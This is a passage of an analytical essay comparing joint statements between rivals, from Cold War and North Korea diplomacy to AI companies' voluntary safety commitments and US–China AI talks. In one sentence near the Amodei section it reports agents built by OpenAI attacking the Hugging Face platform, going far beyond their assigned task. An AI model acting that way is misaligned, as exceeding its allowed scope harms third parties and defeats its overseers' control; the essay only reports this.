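After two years of talks in Beijing, North Korea promised on 19 September 2005 to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs". The promise was part of a joint statement with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. In return, the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. These promises were more definite than anything in the Basic Principles, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would act first.

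The worst disagreement was about a light-water reactor, which North Korea wanted for electricity and the Americans did not want to supply. This type of reactor is less convenient for making bomb material. In the statement, the other parties agreed to discuss the subject "at an appropriate time".

The wording allowed two interpretations of the "appropriate time." Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said that same day that it would come only after North Korea had verifiably eliminated its weapons and returned to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea's foreign ministry answered the next day that Washington should not even dream of disarmament before it provided the reactor.

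The immediate cause of the first breakdown was a financial dispute, not the quarrel over the reactor. Days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

The parties recovered from this by negotiating more specific terms. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days in exchange for 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It missed the deadline because it was waiting for the frozen money, but it shut the reactor down in July, and international inspectors confirmed the shutdown. An optimist can fairly say that a general statement led here to a real commitment that both sides kept for a while.

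The negotiations with North Korea broke down over verification. In 2008 North Korea declared how much plutonium it had made, and the Americans wanted inspectors to take samples from the site to check that figure. American officials believed the North Koreans had agreed to this in conversation, but the North Koreans would not put it in writing, and talks in December ended without a protocol. North Korea withdrew from the negotiations in April 2009 and tested another nuclear device in May.

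### One sentence in 1985 and 2022

Reagan and Gorbachev declared in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They too left unsettled a dispute, over the American plan to build missile defences in space. It returned at Reykjavik in October 1986, when they came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons but parted without a deal because Reagan would not confine work on the defences to the laboratory. Four months later Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on space weapons, which made possible the December 1987 treaty on those missiles.

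On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia already had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. It invaded on 24 February, and three days later Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons.

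Putin could say he had kept his word, since there was no nuclear war. A government can sincerely believe that nobody would win such a war and still frighten others with the possibility of one. The sentence doesn't forbid that, and this was the conduct that worried Russia's rivals in February 2022.

Soviet leaders may have learned something from the sentence in 1985, because some of them had suspected Reagan's government of planning to fight and win a nuclear war. It was not entirely new, since Reagan had been saying it in speeches since 1982. By 2022 any nuclear power could repeat it without surprising anyone. The circumstances better explain why events after the two statements differed. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing nuclear arms since March 1985, and Gorbachev wanted a less expensive rivalry. In early 2022 Putin was about to start a war.

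### The cases compared

The following table sets these cases beside the declarations on outer space and European security.

| Statement | Precision | Verification | Follow-up body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCloy–Zorin, 1961 | Detailed aims, no dates or numbers | Promised, but its scope openly disputed | Disarmament committee in Geneva | Deadlock on general disarmament |
| Outer space, 1963 | General rules, with a clear ban on orbital weapons in the companion resolution | Each side's own surveillance | UN legal subcommittee | Treaty in 1967 |
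| Basic Principles, 1972 | Vague | None | None for crises | Accusations over the October war and Angola |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Definite conduct, no fixed distances | Crews could see violations | Annual meeting of the navies | Fewer incidents, and meetings until at least 2021 |
| Helsinki, 1975 | Vague principles, numerical rules for announcing exercises | None at first | Regular follow-up meetings | Stockholm Document in 1986 |
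| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | One general sentence | None | Arms talks already under way | Missile treaty in 1987 |
| Six-Party statement, 2005 | Definite goal, no order of steps | Promised, but without procedures | Further rounds of talks | Reactor shut down in 2007, talks abandoned in 2009 |
| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | The same sentence as in 1985 | None | Regular meetings of the five | War in Ukraine seven weeks later |

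Most of the declarations that failed had a follow-up body, so having one did not guarantee success. The American and Soviet navies had specific matters to discuss when they met, while the committee in Geneva had a dispute that neither government would let its delegates settle. Verification mattered most when a party could gain by cheating in secret, as North Korea could by hiding plutonium. Secretly putting a few warheads in orbit offered no such gain.

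These eight well-known cases come from a great many statements, most of them forgotten. They are also hard to interpret because rivals tend to sign when relations are already improving. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, lists an agreed approach to missile limits in May 1971, an agreement on access to Berlin in September and the announcement of the Moscow summit in October, all before the Basic Principles. Optimists can therefore credit such a text with cooperation that was already developing.

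Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and blame a statement for a decline it did not cause. If leaders sign when relations are unusually good, relations will probably get worse afterwards even if the statement has no effect. The State Department historians describe the 1972 summit as the high point of détente, so the decline that followed is weak evidence that the principles did harm. The American reply to Brezhnev in October 1973 is better evidence because it cites the principles, but it shows only that they were useful in an argument, not that they made the argument worse.

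Some rivals sign statements of principles when relations are bad. McCloy and Zorin agreed on theirs a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and in the same month the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests. The five powers prepared their 2022 statement for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where countries without nuclear weapons were expected to complain about slow disarmament. In both cases the signatories had an outside audience to satisfy, so they could sign without being on good terms, and neither statement led to what it promised. This fits the suspicion that the state of relations matters more than the statement, although two cases are weak evidence.

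The Moscow summit comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same governments signed both texts within five days. The narrow agreement lasted, while the broad one became a source of grievance. But the two differed in subject as much as in drafting. Collisions hurt both navies, whereas each superpower hoped to gain from the conflicts in the Middle East and Africa, so precise rules and annual meetings might not have restrained either of them in Angola.

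In December 1977 American and Soviet officials began narrower talks, on limiting arms sales to other countries. George's book considers these talks as a possible first step towards preventing crises. They collapsed a year later when the Americans refused to discuss the regions the Soviet delegation had named.

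## What AI companies did after signing common commitments

The leading AI companies have signed at least four common statements since May 2023, and no company risked a penalty by ignoring what it had signed. Apart from a few leaked memos, their internal records are not public, so the rest of the evidence is what they published, which outsiders they let in, and how they treated a rival in trouble.

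In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the earliest statement, a single sentence calling on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did several Chinese scholars. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites the signatures as grounds for assuming that governments negotiating limits on AI would take its dangers as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s.

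A one-sentence statement is a weak basis for trust between rivals. The Chinese signatories were mostly academics, who do not decide which models Alibaba or Huawei trains. The American executives could sign sincerely and keep racing, because someone who fears extinction from AI and thinks his competitors are careless has a reason to stay ahead of them. All three companies went on to train much more powerful models. The organisers complained that Meta had not signed, and the other companies probably learned more from its absence than from the signatures.

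### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

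Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on research into social risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they did not or if the search found nothing. The researchers used evidence up to the end of 2024.

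The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The top six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60 percent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the overall average implies that they averaged a little over half. This matters to a company deciding whether to rely on a rival's restraint, because a thief who copies a model the rival is holding back can use it at once.

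Wang and colleagues found that the White House and the companies had created no mechanism to monitor whether anyone kept the commitments, or to inform the public. A company that scored zero may therefore have acted on a commitment without disclosing it. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. Some commitments also suited some signatories poorly, since companies that mostly don't develop models had promised to protect model weights.

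High scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers' automated search covered everything since the beginning of 2023 and so could count work done before the commitments. For example, OpenAI hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it that March, four months before it promised the White House such tests. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

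The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the first wording, a company that stayed just behind the leaders could keep releasing new models without having to test them.

### Frontier safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to state what level of danger the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Four more companies joined later.

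By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, according to METR, an American group that tests AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can account for at most nine. Most of those nine appeared around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, which was the deadline for publishing, and this suggests that the deadline mattered. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. xAI published a draft, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and released the final version in August.

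The response to the Seoul commitments is the best evidence that a common statement made AI companies act. Signatories had to produce a specific document by a set date, and anyone could see which of them had not. Even so, eight signatories, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, were missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline.

A company's framework can help its rivals because it shows where the company says it would stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could describe the same ability in their frameworks while only one treated it as intolerable. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but that promise soon came under pressure.

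### Restraint that depends on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

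In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were speeding ahead. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

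Both companies were describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also shows it. This is probably more honest than an unconditional promise that nobody believed, and it may reassure a rival with the same preference. But the two clauses are badly designed for building trust. OpenAI's allows it to lower its standards when a rival is careless, but doesn't oblige it to raise them when a rival is careful. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all lower their standards to those of the least careful company.

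Anthropic's condition has a different defect. If two companies are level and each would pause if the other did, neither pauses, because neither has a significant lead. The company most likely to pause under such a rule is one far enough ahead to lose little by it, and its rivals get no promise about what will happen once they catch up.

The removal is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic had joined the promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. But each company sets its own thresholds, so nobody could declare a breach. Within two years of Seoul, two of the signatories most associated with safety had written into their policies that they could not count on the others to hold back. One would not expect such statements if the Seoul promises had reduced distrust between the companies.

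### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it was refusing a US Department of Defense demand to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff the night before the deadline that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. The next day he said on television that he mostly trusted Anthropic despite their differences. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in, and that this would work only while none of the companies knew where the others stood. These statements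 closely fit the theory that stating shared principles reduces distrust between rivals.

Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. That night Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network.

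OpenAI said its contract respected both red lines. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but any surveillance had to comply with existing law. It could not use them to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters and have its engineers involved, which it said protected the red lines better than contract wording alone. It also opposed the action against Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. After an outcry, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

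Amodei disputed that the two companies had defended the same limits. In a memo to staff, which The Information reported on 4 March, he called OpenAI's account of the deal "straight up lies" and its safeguards largely "safety theater". He later apologized for the tone.

The two companies had affirmed the same principle but meant different commitments by it. OpenAI was willing to let existing law and Pentagon policy define the forbidden uses. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if Congress changed the law or an official rewrote the policy. This dispute over a real contract followed the same course as the invented one between Alder and Birch, including the accusation of bad faith. OpenAI's claim to agree with Anthropic made matters worse. Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days earlier without claiming to share Anthropic's limits, yet Amodei mainly attacked OpenAI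 in his memo.

Some solidarity remained among employees. When Anthropic sued the government in March, several dozen OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They had never signed a joint statement with Anthropic's engineers, and they acted as individuals, as the scientists in Singapore had.

### Amodei's proposal and Altman's answer

Six months after that memo, Amodei asked his competitors for much more. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had two reasons: AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and in July agents built by OpenAI had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, going far beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months,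 more capable agents acting this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He hoped slowing down would gain a year or two for safety research.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what anyone else did.

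Altman replied that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

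Altman's pledge was still the closest recorded case of one developer reciprocating another's offer. Embedded evaluators are also a better signal than most. By Kydd's argument, an act reassures a rival only if it hurts an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one. Every company that admits outsiders risks leaks and embarrassment, but a company that is secretly cutting corners also risks exposure. The signal works only once the evaluators have arrived and are free to report what they find, because even an untrustworthy company can promise to admit them at little risk.

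Altman did not match the second step, which contains the actual slowdown, and could not easily have done so alone. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back products are suspect under competition law because they usually hurt customers.

A matching pledge does not prove that Altman had come to trust Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November follow-up that proposes legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps, Amodei (2026) gives another explanation for why AI companies copy each other's good practices. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he claims, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.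 He says the same sometimes happens with customers.

If he is right, competition for engineers can spread safety measures between companies that distrust each other completely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that applicants who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful systems, which induces others to race. He considers the standards it sets for the industry far too low to make up for that.

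Amodei answers such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices would be costly signals if rivals could verify them. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices near-term gains to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

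### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia went to the White House and signed the accord with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Like most statements that rivals sign together, the accord was much milder than the proposal before it, and it contained nothing about pace.

The accord's four layers are internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the full wording, under which companies should also prevent their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and the committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

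The signatories end the text by stating that, whether or not the law requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The complaint that they only "believe" companies "should" do these things is therefore slightly unfair. A signatory that never hired an auditor would have broken its word, though PYMNTS's headline, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), suggests it would have faced no other consequence.

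Several executives attended the meeting without signing. Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and two executives of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the interesting non-signers, because both train AI models, made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The public record does not show whether they refused, in which case their competitors learned something, or were never asked, in which case the missing signatures mean very little.

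The provision for auditors is the most useful part of the accord, but also the least finished. The accord leaves open what auditors must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, give it a narrow list of things to examine, and publish a favourable report. Another could submit to a thorough examination by auditors with no ties to it, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

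Even a good audit would do little for trust between the companies. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the developer's own board, so a rival might learn only that the developer has an auditor. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, but did not mention competitors.

On the day of the signing, Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. A company that can raise that much elsewhere gives up less by waiting, even when a rival is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was. Delaying a share sale also does not slow the development of a model.

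### What had happened by December

In 2023 nobody was assigned to check on the companies, but this time the government created a body that could at least summon them again. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an interagency group that will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The group told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

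On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of all six signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which had become part of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set:

| Layer of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
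| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Nine weeks after the signing, the companies had a timetable. In September they had affirmed that someone should audit them, without saying when. In December they made promises, and at least the one about the auditor has a date on which outsiders can check it. The statement of shared principles had begun to turn into specific commitments, and the obvious reason is that officials summoned the signatories to discuss it.

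The timetable suggests that some companies probably had to do something new. If every signatory already had all four layers, as AI Central claimed, none of them would have needed until the end of the year to form a team and hire an auditor. These companies may, however, have only renamed existing arrangements. The obligation on board committees is the weakest, because companies promised only to aim to hold a meeting.

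The December meeting left Desai's questions open, as far as the published terms show. The terms include no qualifications for the auditor, no rule on conflicts of interest and no requirement to publish the findings. They also omit the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September. A company can hide information much more easily from an auditor who visits once a year than from an evaluator with an employee's access, so it could meet every date in the table and still give its rivals less assurance than Amodei's first step would have.

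### Cooperation on record

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

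By the standards set out at the beginning, this is evidence of trust. Each company let a competitor look for faults in its products and tell customers about them. The trust was narrow, though. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had used it in breach of its terms, but promised to keep access open for safety tests. Similarly, the American and Soviet navies still met in Moscow a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan.

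There is little evidence that any common statement led to the tests. The two companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks, but they did not run the tests until two years later. Only two of the sixteen signatories took part, and nothing in the commitments described testing a competitor's model. Researchers at both companies wanted to know how their methods worked on unfamiliar systems, and that interest is enough to explain the tests without the pledge.

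The Frontier Model Forum offers better evidence that the commitments affected what companies did, though more from its later members than from its founders. On 21 July 2023, the companies committed to establish or join a body for sharing information on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum five days later. That is too little time to negotiate such a body, so they must have been planning it while they discussed the commitments, and the text probably described something that these four already meant to do. Amazon and Meta made the same commitment that July and joined the Forum the following May. They may have had other reasons for joining, but it was a specific step that they had committed to take.

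In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, twenty months after promising to do so. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies have shared since. Forum members scored high in Wang and colleagues' study, but this does not show that joining changed their behavior, because companies with large safety teams were likely both to join and to publish more.

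In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to catch Chinese developers copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The report came only a month after Amodei's memo about OpenAI's "straight up lies". OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money when Chinese developers copied their models, so they could cooperate on this without either believing that the other would hold back a dangerous model.

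## What the United States and China have agreed in principle about AI

American officials were accusing China of stealing from American companies long before distillation became a concern. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its own companies a commercial advantage. That promise is the closest precedent for the two countries' understandings on AI, because it concerned conduct that a government can easily hide, Xi was already China's leader, and security companies kept rough counts of hacking afterwards.

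### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Xi made the promise under threat of sanctions. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies in the steel, solar and nuclear industries. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of hackers and of companies that profited from what they stole. At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing such sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate, and Chinese police arrested a few hackers the Americans had identified.

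The promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage ruled out a particular act, so it was more specific than the later statements on AI. The two governments also agreed to hold regular ministerial meetings and open a hotline. But each remained free to spy for national security. If Chinese hackers copied the plans of a jet engine, the plans might be for the air force, an airliner manufacturer, or both. The Americans could detect the theft but not be able to tell its purpose.

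The security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China. The number of networks where it saw them active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The promise cannot have started the steep part of this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganization of the army, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American indictments and threats of sanctions.

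How much the promise accomplished depends on which of these explanations is right. If Xi was bringing freelance army hackers under control for his own reasons, he promised Obama something he already intended to do. If he feared sanctions, the threat changed his conduct and the promise gave him a dignified way to give in. Or the hackers may have become harder to catch. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and its total included spying that the promise allowed. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the summit, starting the day after it.

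The Trump administration reaffirmed the promise with Chinese officials in October 2017. Five months later the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued, and used the finding to justify tariffs. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the limits of the 2015 agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two more men, linking them to China's Ministry of State Security and to break-ins at companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied all of these accusations.

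The administration was in the middle of a trade war and had a motive to find violations, but the indictments were detailed, and several allied governments made the same accusation. I think the threat of sanctions led to a real but temporary reduction, after which the security ministry took over much of the army's work and did it more carefully. The promise remained useful for longer as a standard for criticism. The G20 countries had adopted a version of it in November 2015, so the American allies who accused China in 2018 could say that China had broken its word to them too.

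The dispute has since moved to AI. Before the May 2026 summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). American officials who remember 2015 therefore have some reason to discount a Chinese promise about software that nobody can inspect. Chinese officials may remember that the 2015 promise came with a threat and did not prevent the tariffs.

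### Who signed what with other governments

Both countries have also endorsed AI declarations alongside dozens of other governments, but seldom the same ones.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Political declaration on military AI, drafted by the US | February 2023, revised that November | Signed | Did not sign |
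| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

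At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China sent a vice-minister of science. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that states should help to test new models before release.

At Seoul the following May, ministers from the United States and other countries promised to work on thresholds beyond which AI risks would be severe. China took part but did not sign. In Paris, China then endorsed a text on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States refused to endorse. JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives.

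The United States and China also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping developing countries. Both explicitly excluded military uses.

The United States and China both signed a statement on military AI at The Hague in 2023, but neither endorsed the declaration in Spain in February 2026, which only 35 of the 85 countries present supported. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. His description fits an assurance game just as well, in which each side prefers to accept limits if it expects the others to do the same.

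According to Alder and Birch's arithmetic, a refusal to sign a mild text should be informative. But the Chinese and American refusals are hard to interpret because each has an innocent explanation. China avoids texts drafted by the United States and its allies, and the second Trump administration dislikes multilateral AI rules of almost any kind. A refusal reveals the most about a government's intentions when the government objects to a single sentence, as China may have done in September 2024.

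### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Seoul blueprint of September 2024 included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

American officials had been seeking something like this for at least a year. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. The two leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match an existing American, British and French commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the promised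 talks.

Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists participants at the Geneva talks from China's foreign ministry, the US State Department, the US National Security Council, and economic, science and internet agencies. It mentions neither country's defence ministry. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. According to Asia Financial, the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms that July because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Little of the bargaining between then and November is public.

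The Lima sentence is narrower than the policy the United States had already adopted. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The blueprint that China declined to sign used similar language. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. If a Chinese system detected an apparent incoming missile, classified it as a real attack and recommended a response, a leader would only have to approve that response to satisfy the Lima sentence. This difference may explain why China accepted the Lima sentence but not the blueprint, although it may also have preferred to make the concession to Biden directly.

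The difference matters more as warning times shrink, because a leader with a few minutes to respond has little chance to check a computer's assessment. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the capacity to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the first enemy warhead lands.

The sentence repeated existing US policy, so it required nothing new of the United States. Americans learned slightly more about China from it, because China had not joined the three Western powers in making such a commitment. But the two leaders did not say which systems they meant, agree on a way to check them or schedule another meeting. *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report carried by The Standard in May 2026, said that little further cooperation had followed.

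### A dialogue with two names

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol, partly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework. Officials first met under the new arrangement in September, days before the two leaders announced the dialogue again in Washington.

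Bessent first used the Chinese name for the dialogue, telling reporters on 21 September that it was "going to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). By the end of the week the White House was calling it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) repeats the White House claim that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which Beijing did not accept.

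The American and Chinese accounts from September agree on more than the dispute over names suggests. The American terms come from a fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese terms come from a commerce ministry statement summarized in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times).

| | American text | Chinese text |
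|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | Before the end of November |

The two governments' commitments match closely on practical matters. Both promised the same meeting by roughly the same date and the same kind of channel, so an outsider could check whether they kept at least some of their promises. The term "superintelligence" could still cause trouble, because researchers normally use it for a future system that outperforms people at almost everything. A government that did not want to report an accident could say that the system involved was not a superintelligence.

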